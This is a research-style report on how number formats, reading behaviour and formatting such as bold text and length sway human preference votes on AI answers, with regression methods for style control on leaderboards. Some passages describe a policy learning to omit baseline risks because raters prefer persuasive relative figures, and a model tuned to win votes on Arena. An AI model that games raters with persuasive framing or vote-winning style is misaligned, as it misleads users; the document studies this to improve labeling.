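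An AI answer can picture only the people who are harmed, using emoji alone. For a side effect that four in 100 people get, it can show four warning emoji and leave out the other 96 people. The experiments used figures, asterisks and bars rather than emoji, but in the studies that varied the shape of the icons, the shape made no difference to how large the risk felt.

### Gains and losses

An operation that 90% of patients survive can be described by its survival rate (gain framing) or its 10% death rate (loss framing). Ancker and colleagues report 11 findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working. In all of them, people judged success more likely when they read the chance of success than when they read the chance of failure. Of the eight findings on bad outcomes, four show that loss framing makes the harm seem more likely, and four show no effect.

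Framing also affects intentions. There is strong evidence that people are more willing to choose a treatment when they read its chance of success, and less willing when they read the chance of a side effect rather than the chance of avoiding it. However, people did not clearly favor either frame in the four findings on preference. A rater with no preference between two wordings could therefore still form a better impression of the treatment in one answer than in the other.

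In a study by Perneger and Agoritsas, people picked the better of two drugs more reliably from death rates than from survival rates, although survival rates are the more attractive frame. This is perhaps because 10% and 20% look further apart than 90% and 80%. But in the other trial in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, framing made no difference to comprehension, perceived effectiveness or readiness to use a treatment. That trial had only 91 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect.

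### One drug, two true answers

Relative changes are probably the clearest case in which a persuasive number can be a poor guide. Suppose a user asks whether a drug is worth taking to prevent a stroke, and two answers describe the same evidence:

- **Answer A:** The drug halves your risk of a stroke.
- **Answer B:** The drug lowers your risk of a stroke over the next year from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

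Both are correct, and the benefit can be calculated in three ways:

- relative risk reduction = (2/1,000 − 1/1,000) ÷ (2/1,000) = 50%
- absolute risk reduction = 2/1,000 − 1/1,000 = 1/1,000, or 0.1 percentage points
- number needed to treat = 1 ÷ (1/1,000) = 1,000 people for each stroke prevented

A reader can work out from B that the drug halves the risk, but can't get B's figures from A. A drug that lowered the risk from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000 would also halve it, and only ten people would have to take that drug to prevent one stroke. B is therefore the better answer for someone weighing the benefit against side effects and cost.

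In their review of understanding, Benda and colleagues found weak evidence that people calculate the absolute benefit more accurately from before-and-after percentages, but that relative reductions help them pick the more effective of two treatments. Relative figures might therefore serve well enough for a user who has already decided to take a drug and is choosing between two.

A rater may nevertheless prefer A. In their review of perceived effectiveness and behavior, Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people judge treatments as more effective when they read the relative reduction. In 14 of 17 findings, relative figures also led to stronger intentions to act than before-and-after risks or the difference between them. An answer that makes a drug seem more effective could easily seem more helpful to a rater.

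But a rater might find the drug more appealing as A describes it and still choose B because B's numbers look more careful. The rater also sees both answers, and so learns from B the starting risk that A leaves out. That could make "halves" less persuasive or show the rater that A is incomplete.

If A usually wins, training on the labels will teach the policy to leave out the starting risk. Counts of bold phrases and list items would not reveal this, because A and B differ only in wording. Giving both figures would supply the missing information, but the relative figure might still sway raters. In one study, adding the relative reduction to before-and-after percentages made a treatment seem more effective.

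### Measuring comprehension or fixing the format

Participants in these experiments judged drugs, vaccines and toothpaste, not AI answers, and most read only one version rather than comparing two. The results give good reason to suspect that number formats affect preference labels, but a labeling team would have to measure the size of the effect.

Preference and comprehension sometimes agree. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* describes a survey by Durand and colleagues of people enrolled in Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. Respondents understood risks better from bar graphs than from icon arrays and also preferred the bar graphs. A team that records only preferences cannot tell whether preference and comprehension agree, as they did in this survey, or differ, as they did for the stroke drug.

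One remedy is to ask a comprehension question when an answer depends on a number. For the stroke drug, the question could be "Of 1,000 people who take the drug for a year, how many avoid a stroke because of it?" The correct reply is one. The team should ask people who have read only one of the answers, since anyone who has read both can take the figure from B. If most raters prefer A but its readers guess 500, the team should not train on that preference without correcting for the misunderstanding. The question checks only one fact, so the team should use it alongside the preference label.

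The other remedy is a fixed number format. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide by Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and Edwards for people who write patient decision aids, recommends a consistent format and advises against 1-in-X ratios and changing denominators. It also recommends saying whom a risk applies to and over what period, as in "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes." A labeling team could adopt the same rules and require answers that describe a change in risk to give both the starting risk and the new one.

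A fixed format might also make AI judges more consistent. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* tested whether 20 language models' choices between gambles followed a consistent order of preference. They did so more often when the chance of winning appeared as a percentage than as a fraction.

The simplest way to standardize the format is to instruct the model before it writes the answers, so that raters judge the same text the reward model later receives. Editors who convert the numbers afterwards have to store the edited version for training. They also cannot convert "halves" into a before-and-after risk unless they look up the starting risk themselves, and raters would then credit the model with information it left out.

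## How raters read two answers on a screen

Anyone who trains a reward model on preference labels assumes that raters read both answers well enough to compare them. Researchers have recently begun to check this by recording where people look while they judge AI output. They found that raters often leave the end of an answer unread and tend to read more of the answer they choose. There are only a few such studies, and each recording method has its own distortions.

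### Three ways to record reading

A reader's eyes jump along a line and pause on some of the words, in what researchers call fixations. A laboratory eye tracker lights the eyes with infrared and follows them with a camera. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026) report in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* that a good laboratory tracker has an average error of about half a degree of visual angle. On a typical screen that is 1.4 letters, so the tracker usually identifies the right word. But the equipment is expensive and participants have to come to it, which keeps samples small. The recorded position can also drift up or down by a line. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) corrected for this drift in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, and they dropped two of their 26 participants because the data were poor.

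Webcams let people take part at home, and researchers can usually tell from webcam estimates which of two panels a rater is looking at, but not which word. The usual software, WebGazer, runs in the browser and has an average error of 4.17 degrees, or more than 12 letters. Serrano-Carot and colleagues calculate that achieving laboratory accuracy with it would require letters so large that only 18 fit on a line. Lighting varies from home to home, and webcams take few pictures per second. In *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?*, which recorded the same sessions with several methods at once, WebGazer detected eye movements later than an infrared tracker and placed them less accurately. Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026) report in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking* that its performance also depends on the device and the set-up.

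The remaining method needs no camera. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024) blurs all the text except a small region around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path shows what the person read and for how long. This works with hundreds of people online, but it slows them down. The blur also hides much of what a rater would normally take in at a glance, such as a bold phrase further down the page, so the method is better at showing how far people read than what catches their eye.

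With any of these methods, a reader may have read a word even if no pause was recorded on it. People often take in "a" and "the" without stopping on them. They also read more selectively when they have a task. Participants in *ZuCo 2.0* (2019) made fewer fixations when they read sentences for a specific annotation task than when they read normally. A rater who only wants to know how long to boil an egg can skip most of an answer and still judge it well.

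### What raters skip and what they reread

The largest study of raters is *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which used the blurred-text method to produce a dataset called PreferRead. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers online. Each person picked the more helpful answer in each of ten pairs, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The pairs came from an older public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. The researchers left out the longest tenth to spare participants very long texts. Among the rest, chosen answers averaged 142 words and rejected answers averaged 130.

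Participants skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, or roughly 17% and 11% of the words, given the average lengths. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more toward the end, especially in rejected answers. By a looser measure they skipped far more, since the mouse rested for at least 160 milliseconds on only about 55% of the words. That measure includes small words that readers don't need to stop on.

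De Langis and colleagues counted any return to the prompt or an answer as rereading, ignoring visits of less than a second. Participants reread something in 54% of the judgments. They returned to the answer they chose in 38% of cases, to the prompt in 26%, and to the rejected answer in 25%. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned last to their chosen answer. The researchers suggest that this was a final check before submitting. If so, raters more often use that check to confirm their choice than to reconsider the answer they rejected.

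Two people who judged the same pair of answers agreed 59% of the time. Those who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often. Answers that are similar in quality could easily cause both the switching and the disagreement.

Raters read almost the same share of the words when they agreed (58%) as when they disagreed (57%), and de Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm the labels. This is only mildly reassuring, because three raters who all stop before the last paragraph can agree perfectly and all miss the same mistake in it.

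In the laboratory study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, the 24 remaining participants read two answers of about 58 words each, one after the other, and then chose between them. They too did not fixate on about half of the words, but here the rejected answers got slightly more reading time and more fixations per word than the preferred ones.

The two results may not conflict. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues sorted the answers by the labels in the original dataset, but their participants agreed with those labels only 58% of the time, so many of the "rejected" answers were ones the reader had preferred. The answers were also so short that readers had little to skip at the end. And time per word is a different measure from how far a person reads, because readers slow down on a clumsy or surprising sentence.

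In one example from PreferRead, someone asked for interesting flavorings for beef patties, and one answer digressed into the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. The rater's mouse lingered on that odd phrase, but the rater still chose the answer. An analyst could not tell from the time alone whether the rater was interested, amused or confused.

### Whether reading more causes the choice

In PreferRead, raters read more of the answer they chose, and there are several possible explanations. De Langis and colleagues conjecture that raters can often recognize a poor answer early and stop reading it. Raters may also come to prefer an answer because they have spent more time on it. Or they may have already decided and be looking at their choice as they get ready to click.

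In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They divided their attention about evenly until roughly one second before they pressed a key. Their gaze then shifted toward the image they were about to choose, and in about 80% of comparisons they were looking at it when they pressed the key.

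The last image a person looked at predicted their choice with 76% accuracy, but the first did not predict it. People looked at the chosen image only slightly longer over the whole trial, for 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13 for the other. They switched between the images more often when they felt unsure, which resembles the back-and-forth reading in PreferRead. As with the snack experiments, the timing may not carry over to text.

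The late shift of gaze may come after the decision, rather than while the preference is forming. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, reanalyzed several experiments in which people chose between snacks. In their model, gaze has no influence on the decision and moves to the chosen snack once the person has silently decided. This model reproduced both the late shift and the tendency to choose the snack looked at last. It did not fully explain why people look longer overall at the snack they choose, so some of the link between looking and choosing probably arises earlier.

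Where people look can also change what they prefer, at least slightly. Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, steered people's gaze while they chose between a sure 100 points and a gamble with a 50% chance of a larger prize. When the researchers drew their attention to the gamble, people found it as attractive as the sure offer if the prize was 266 points. With attention drawn to the sure offer, the prize had to be 283 points, about 6% more, for the gamble to match it. The effect was modest, and the task was very unlike reading two explanations.

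The question raters are asked may also matter. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, people sometimes chose the item they liked and sometimes the one they disliked. As the title indicates, their attention served the goal of the task rather than simply favoring the more valuable item. The time a rater spends on an answer therefore doesn't directly measure how much they like it.

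If reading more of an answer makes raters like it more, headings that get them to read further could win votes even when the content is no better. If raters read more only because they already like the answer, headings would have to win votes in some other way. In both cases, a rater who did not read the end of an answer did not use it in the decision.

### Left panel, right panel and scrolling

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded people in conditions closer to ordinary use. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 interactions with 59 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. In 695 of these, workers compared two answers side by side, and in the rest they rated one answer at a time. The workers picked a topic and asked their own questions about it, and four widely used models supplied the answers. The website logged the mouse position and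 WebGazer's gaze estimate about ten times a second.

Workers gave most of their attention to the early part of an answer. They quickly reached the end of short answers and then reread them, but they lingered near the beginning of long answers and advanced more slowly.

Attention also fell in different places in the two panels. It was concentrated on the opening words in the right panel, and on the end of the first line and the start of the lines below it in the left panel. Workers also moved through the left answer faster. Chang and colleagues conclude that the layout changes where people look, which is plausible. But WebGazer is so inaccurate that, even with the large type they used, it is doubtful exactly which words workers looked at, and an error that differed between the two sides of the screen could produce a similar pattern. PreferRead, which also placed the answers at random, found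 no tendency to choose either position, so reading the panels differently does not necessarily change how people vote.

Long answers overflowed their boxes, and workers had to scroll to see the rest. Chang and colleagues found that mouse and gaze moved together more closely in medium and long answers than in short ones, where the link was loose, and they attribute this to scrolling. The true link is probably weaker than it looks, because the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, and WebGazer keeps recalibrating itself on the assumption that people look where the mouse moves.

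Workers differed a great deal in how they read. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all. These differences remained even after Chang and colleagues had removed 24 workers, mostly for reading too little and writing weak summaries of the conversation. A labeling team that does not screen workers this way should expect more skipping.

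Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which answer each worker preferred. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, and a model that also used gaze and mouse movements was right 64% of the time. In that model, the further a worker had read into the right-hand answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. This agrees with PreferRead, but neither study establishes whether people prefer an answer because they read more of it or read more of it because they prefer it.

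To learn whether the structure of an answer affects how people look at it, the researchers also had the website randomly tell the models to reply in bullet points. They do not report a separate comparison of gaze with and without bullets. They report only that information about this instruction did not help predict preferences. The prediction model either did not use it or did worse with it, so they left it out.

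This is weak evidence that bullet points have no effect. If both answers in a pair came with the same instruction, the instruction could not favor either one. Chang and colleagues also dropped the identity of the model that wrote each answer for the same reason, which does not show that all four models were equally good. With only 695 comparisons, the prediction model could easily have missed a modest effect.

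### How an unread ending can bias a label

Suppose a rater compares two answers about soft-boiled eggs. The first is 400 words long and opens with the cooking time in bold and a numbered list, but its last paragraph advises keeping the cooked eggs on the kitchen counter for three days, which is unsafe. The second is plain, shorter and correct throughout. The rater reads only the top of each and picks the first because it looks well organized and has more content, without seeing the unsafe advice.

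Measurements show that raters read the beginning of an answer more than the end, and that they choose between answers they have not finished. The studies do not show how much of a 400-word answer raters leave unread. The answers in PreferRead averaged only about 140 words, and the longest had 338. Raters probably skip a larger share of longer answers, since the workers in IFLLM lingered near the beginning of those.

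Raters may judge the text they haven't read by an answer's bold opening and visible size, but this is an inference. A rater who stops early still has to assume something about the rest, and has little else to go on. In both PreferRead and the laboratory study, chosen answers were longer than rejected ones, which is consistent with this inference but equally consistent with longer answers being better. The snack experiments, in which brightness influenced quick choices most, also support the inference, but only by analogy.

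Early structure can also help for a good reason, since an answer that opens with its conclusion puts the most useful content where raters read, and many users probably stop early too. These studies don't show which effect is stronger, because none reports how people read the same content with and without formatting.

A rater who never reads the storage advice cannot object to it. How often this happens is unknown, because none of the studies planted errors near the end of answers and counted how many raters caught them. But even moderate skipping could matter. For example, raters who reach the last paragraph might choose the safe answer 90% of the time, while those who stop early might choose the tidier, unsafe one 75% of the time. If 40% of raters stopped early, the unsafe answer would win 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 75% = 36% of comparisons, instead of the 10% it would win if everyone read to the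 end. In a Bradley-Terry model, the safe answer's score lead would shrink from about 2.2 to 0.6.

De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later part of each answer, which would at least show who had read it. Without a check like this, the reward model receives all 400 words, including the paragraph the rater skipped, with a label marking the whole answer as better.

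## Measuring presentation effects in votes already collected

Every team has its raters' votes, even though few can record how those raters read. With enough votes, an analyst can estimate how strongly length, bold text or lists correlate with winning, controlling for which models were competing. This correlation can't show by itself that formatting changed anyone's choice.

### From stored votes to an estimate

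The usual method adds measurements of presentation to the Bradley-Terry regression that turns votes into scores:

1. Reconstruct each answer as it stood at the moment of the vote.
2. Count the features of interest in each answer, such as tokens, headings, list items and bold phrases.
3. Subtract answer B's count from answer A's.
4. Divide each difference by its standard deviation across all votes, so that one unit means a typical difference for that feature.
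5. Fit the regression with the models' scores and these differences together.
6. Refit it on many random resamples of the votes to see how much the estimates vary.

To prepare the votes for their study of the French voting site Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues removed the turns that followed the vote and the hidden reasoning that some stored answers contained. They kept one vote per conversation and dropped ties, whereas Scale AI counted each tie as half a win.

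A simple text search can count the formatting elements in an answer. It counts a phrase between two pairs of asterisks as bold and a line that starts with one to six number signs as a heading. The formatted egg answer has two bold phrases and three list items, and the plain paragraph has none.

Analysts scale the differences in several ways, and coefficients from studies that scale differently are not comparable. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length before normalizing it. An answer of 40 tokens then differs from one of 20 by 20/60, or 0.33, while 520 tokens differ from 500 by only 0.02. This fits Weber's law, which holds that people notice relative differences in size. The drawback is that, for rare features, one bold phrase against none gives the maximum value of 1, and so do thirty against none. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval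 uses tanh(difference ÷ standard deviation), which never exceeds 1, however large the difference. Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the plain difference, and in their larger regressions they capped the most extreme 1% at each end.

The regression itself is a small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(score A − score B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

Here d₁ might be the standardized difference in bold text and d₂ the difference in list items. The regression estimates the coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ from the votes, and each extra unit of d₁ multiplies A's win odds by e^γ₁. If every γ is zero, the regression reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The model scores from the extended regression, called style-controlled scores, estimate how the models would fare against each other if their answers did not differ in the measured features.

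The regression's score for each model matters because popular models may also format heavily. When Zilinskas and colleagues left the scores out of their fullest regression, win odds were 29.1% higher for each standard deviation of extra bold text. With the scores included, the figure was 11.0%. In a dataset where both answers always come from the same policy, the two scores cancel and only the formatting terms remain. The analyst then can't mistake a strong model's habits for an effect of formatting, but could still credit formatting for wins that were due to better content.

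For the last step, resampling, Zilinskas and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random samples of the votes, with repeats allowed, and refitted the regression on each to get 95% intervals. This treats every vote as independent. The Compar:IA data contain no user identifiers, so 50 votes from one person who prefers bold text can't be distinguished from votes by 50 people. As a partial check, the researchers resampled whole weeks instead of single votes, which widened the interval for bold only slightly. A team that employs its own raters can do better by resampling raters.

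Small datasets give very imprecise estimates. In Compar:IA's 137,113 votes, each standard deviation increase in bold is associated with an increase in the odds of winning of between 16.0% and 22.4%. The width of this interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so 10,000 similar votes would give a range of roughly 8% to 31%, and 1,000 would give roughly −13% to 63%. A team with 1,000 labels could therefore miss an association as strong as Compar:IA's.

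### What a coefficient means in votes and rating points

Take the central estimate for bold text on Compar:IA, which multiplies win odds by 1.19 for each standard deviation. Leaderboards usually report ratings on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of winning. To convert:

rating points = 400 × ln(1.19) ÷ ln(10) = 400 × 0.174 ÷ 2.303 ≈ 30

If two answers are otherwise evenly matched but one exceeds the other in bold text by two standard deviations, the factor applies twice. The odds that the answer with more bold text wins become 1.19 × 1.19, or about 1.42, which is a probability of 1.42 ÷ 2.42, or about 59%.

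Thirty points is close to the 35-point gap between the first and tenth models in a 2026 text ranking that Arena publishes without style adjustment. A model would gain the full 30 points only if its answers used more bold text than its opponents' answers, by one standard deviation on average, and only if the association reflected a real effect of bold text.

### From length control to style control

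Analysts first used this kind of regression to correct AI judges. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, from early 2024, adjusted an AI judge's verdicts for length alone. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extended the idea to human votes in the LMSYS post. LMSYS was then the research group behind Chatbot Arena, a public voting site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. The post's method, called style control, adjusted for answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists.

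Some ranks changed considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. The top model in the overall ranking did not change.

In a regression on length, lists, headings and bold text, LMSYS found that length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. That multiplies the win odds by e^0.249, or about 1.28, for each normalized unit. The other three coefficients were all about 0.03 or less. The French votes differ from these results, which on their own might suggest that voters care about length and hardly notice formatting.

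### Formatting in the French votes

Compar:IA opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas and colleagues ran a regression on its decisive French-language votes, which covered 116 models, with five kinds of formatting as predictors. They then added length and several measures of language, such as readability and vocabulary variety, which reduced the sample to 127,092 votes because some measurements were missing.

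The percentages below are changes in win odds for each standard deviation by which one answer exceeded the other. Every regression also included the models' scores.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
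| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Bold text had the strongest association of the five in every version. The drop from 19.0% to 11.0% is not due to the smaller sample, because the formatting-only estimate for bold on the same 127,092 votes was 20.4%.

In the fullest regression, length was associated with 8.3% higher win odds, a smaller association than for bold. Vocabulary variety had a larger association than length, at 16.8%. The researchers measured it as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, so it is almost unrelated to answer length. They don't call it vocabulary richness because an answer full of technical terms would also score highly. Readability formulas added little.

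The researchers also tested whether one formatting feature changes the effect of another, for example whether bold text matters more in an answer that already has headings. They found no clear case among all ten pairs of features. With formatting alone, the regression identified the winner in 63.5% of the votes used to fit it. Including all the measurements raised this only slightly, to 64.2%.

### Why single coefficients are unstable

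Answers with more bold text tend to have more lists and headings too, and long answers have more of all three. Suppose that answers with one standard deviation more bold text nearly always have one standard deviation more list items, and that such answers have 22% higher win odds, which is about 0.20 on the log-odds scale of the coefficients. Bold text and list items could each contribute 0.10, or bold text could contribute 0.20 and list items nothing, or bold text 0.25 and list items −0.05. These three possibilities predict nearly the same votes, so the analyst can separate them only with the few pairs in which one answer has more bold text and the other has more list items.

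The sum of the coefficients is therefore much more certain than the way it divides between them. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Adding or removing one feature can also move the others a long way, as it did on Chatbot Arena:

| Features LMSYS included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
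|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Controlling for length lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. Neither figure is the effect of adding a list to an otherwise unchanged answer. Among the three kinds of formatting, lists ranked first on Chatbot Arena and last on Compar:IA. These rankings don't contradict each other, because the two sites differ in language, models, year and scaling, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to base a rule such as "lists matter more than bold" on either ranking.

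The same regression assumes that each extra unit of a feature has the same effect, which is clearly wrong for length. Zilinskas and colleagues split the French votes at the median length and found that one standard deviation of extra length raised win odds by 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. Because a single length coefficient averages over this difference, an analyst should at least fit short and long answers separately before reporting one.

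For these reasons, it is safer to report the combined effect of several features, or to list the estimates under different choices of features, than to rely on one coefficient. On Compar:IA, the estimate for bold holds up best across these choices. It fell by more than half between the first and last columns of the table but stayed clearly above zero. About a fifth of the votes in the full data were on pairs of models that users had picked themselves. When the researchers used only votes on randomly chosen pairs, the estimate for bold was still 12.4% in the fullest regression.

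### Longer conversations and different tasks

About 89% of the French votes came after a single question and answer. In these votes, one standard deviation of extra bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in votes cast after two or more turns. These estimates cap extreme differences, so they are not directly comparable with the 19% for all votes. When the regression included length and language, the increase was 15.8% after one turn and 3.1% after two or more. The associations for length and vocabulary differed much less between the two groups.

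Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that voters use headings and bold text as cues to what matters in an answer, and rely on them most when they have little other evidence. After several turns, a voter has also seen whether each model follows instructions and accepts corrections. But voters choose whether to continue, and those who do may have harder questions or care more about the answer. The result therefore does not establish that longer conversations make voters less responsive to formatting.

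The counting method could also contribute. The researchers added up bold phrases over the whole conversation, and ten extra phrases are less conspicuous spread over four answers than in one. This can't be the whole explanation, because they added up length the same way, and the association for length fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%.

The pattern is consistent with the snack experiments, in which brightness mattered most in quick choices. But the number of turns is a poor measure of attention, since someone can read a single answer carefully. Labels on single questions may reflect a stronger formatting preference than labels on conversations, so a labeling team should estimate the two separately.

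Associations also varied by task. The researchers sorted the opening prompts into types by searching for French keywords, a method they had not validated. About a third of prompts fitted no category, so the results are only suggestive. Bold text was associated with winning in requests for explanations (+26.7%), code (+28.1%), summaries (+34.7%) and advice (+38.9%). For translation, the estimate was −11.8%, with an interval that included zero. Emphasis has no obvious purpose in a translation unless the original also has it.

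Code blocks had almost no association with winning across all votes, but they raised win odds by 13.1% in coding tasks and lowered them by 6.1% in writing tasks. They show a programmer where the code starts and ends, but are of little use to someone who asked for a letter. This looks more like voters rewarding useful formatting than falling for decoration. An analyst who subtracted one average coefficient from every vote would miss this difference between tasks.

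The estimate for bold was positive in all 14 subjects, ranging from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government, with food and cooking at 24.1%. The smaller subjects have wide intervals, so their ranking means little.

### Waiting time and missing formatting at Scale AI

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown leaderboard collects votes during people's own conversations. One of the two answers comes from the model the user was already talking to, and the leaderboard's regression includes a term for any advantage this gives. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The two figures don't add up to 100% partly because users could also call a tie.

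These raw win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers. If the better models on the leaderboard also wrote longer answers, part of the gap is due to their quality. The gap is still large enough that a team should check for it in its own data, which only requires sorting votes by the difference in length.

Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth; both wrote unusually long answers. With an adjustment for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second to seventh. It came third when Scale AI adjusted for length, Markdown and loading time together, so how much it seemed to benefit from slow loading depended heavily on what else was in the regression.

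Loading time is hard to control for. A delay adds nothing to an answer, but a model that reasons for longer may answer better. Scale AI found that the slower, reasoning versions of Claude beat the faster ones on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time could therefore also remove some of the benefit of reasoning.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had ranked low partly because of their inconsistent Markdown. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth but left o4-mini in 12th place. Both models might have won more votes if Scale AI had asked them for formatted answers. A statistical correction can only estimate how many more, so a team that can still fix the instructions should do that first.

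### Tone, emoji and a model tuned for votes

Style control removes only the effects of features the analyst measures. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to Chatbot Arena's list of features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They used an AI model to sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the very negative answers came from requests such as "Roast me," where the user wanted a harsh answer. Tone can therefore be part of following the instructions, just as a code block can.

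In the regression, very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and neutral tone −0.026. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238. The coefficient for emoji was near zero (−0.004), whereas Compar:IA's voters slightly favored answers with more emoji. Cheerful answers often contain emoji, so the tone categories may account for part of the association between emoji and votes on Chatbot Arena.

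Adjusting for style and tone lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of the plainer Claude 3.7. The Meta model had already caused a dispute. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." The site published more than 2,000 of its votes and added the publicly downloadable version of Maverick.

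Meta had, in effect, entered a model tuned for the contest. The votes alone don't show how much of its success came from presentation. In an example that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, the model still places in the top ten of an unadjusted ranking based on votes released in July 2025. Adjusting for known features lowers such a model's rank, but a developer who optimizes for votes can also find features that no one has thought to count.

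A developer can get some of the same advantage by entering many versions and keeping the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on the site. If the versions differ in style, choosing the winner favors whatever style the voters like. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several anonymous versions before a release. A developer that publishes a score ahead of a model's release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The rule about identical models prevents a repeat of the Maverick case, but developers still have an incentive to tune the released model for votes.

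### What Arena adjusts for now

Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Anyone can rerun the analysis on released votes with the LMArena package. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count toward the rankings, which rules out bias from seeing those names.

Arena has changed its methods since 2024. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site replaced the bootstrap in July 2025 with a formula that gives nearly the same confidence intervals with much less computation. It also began giving more weight to votes on models that appear rarely. That year it also removed repeated prompts, conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its name, and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. These filters matter for measuring presentation because people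 who vote at random, or for a favorite company, dilute or distort every coefficient.

In August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for AI systems that search the web, after noticing that style affected these votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. Search answers contain citations, which the original four features don't cover. An analyst could add the number of citations to the regression, just like the number of bold phrases. But this number would include links whether or not they support the claims they are attached to, so a positive coefficient could mean that voters value evidence or that they are impressed by links. To separate the two, the analyst would have to check the cited pages and count supporting and unsupporting citations as different features.

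In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from some ordinary chats, which it had been interrupting to show users two anonymous answers. In these votes, the left-hand answer had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Perhaps users liked an answer that continued the style they had been reading. Arena added a term for each effect to the regression.

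On Compar:IA, by contrast, the first of the two answers won 49.94% of votes, and PreferRead found no preference for either position. Position effects seem to depend on the screen and the situation, so every team has to check for them in its own votes. The check is easy because random placement makes position unrelated to answer quality. Bold text and length are not randomly assigned, so their coefficients are much harder to interpret.

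### Bias removed or quality removed

Adjusting for presentation can change a model's rank by many places. On Compar:IA, controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th place and Mistral Small from 9th to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The two sets of ratings still had a correlation of 0.985, so most models kept roughly their old positions. When the researchers also controlled for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell by 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose by 43.

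Style control also made a large difference on the site's public leaderboard, where it is the default, on July 27, 2026. It moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, which is some evidence in its favor. But their expectations come from other rankings and from reputation, so this isn't an independent test.

The adjustment may remove votes that heavy formatters did not deserve, or it may penalize them for formatting that was part of a better answer or a sign of one. The regression can produce the same numbers in both cases.

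Suppose voters care only about whether a recipe is complete, and complete recipes are longer. The analyst has no measure of completeness, so length serves as a proxy and gets a positive coefficient. Style control then deducts points from the models that write complete recipes. Suppose instead that voters can't judge recipes and simply pick the longer one. Length again gets a positive coefficient, but this time the same deduction is justified.

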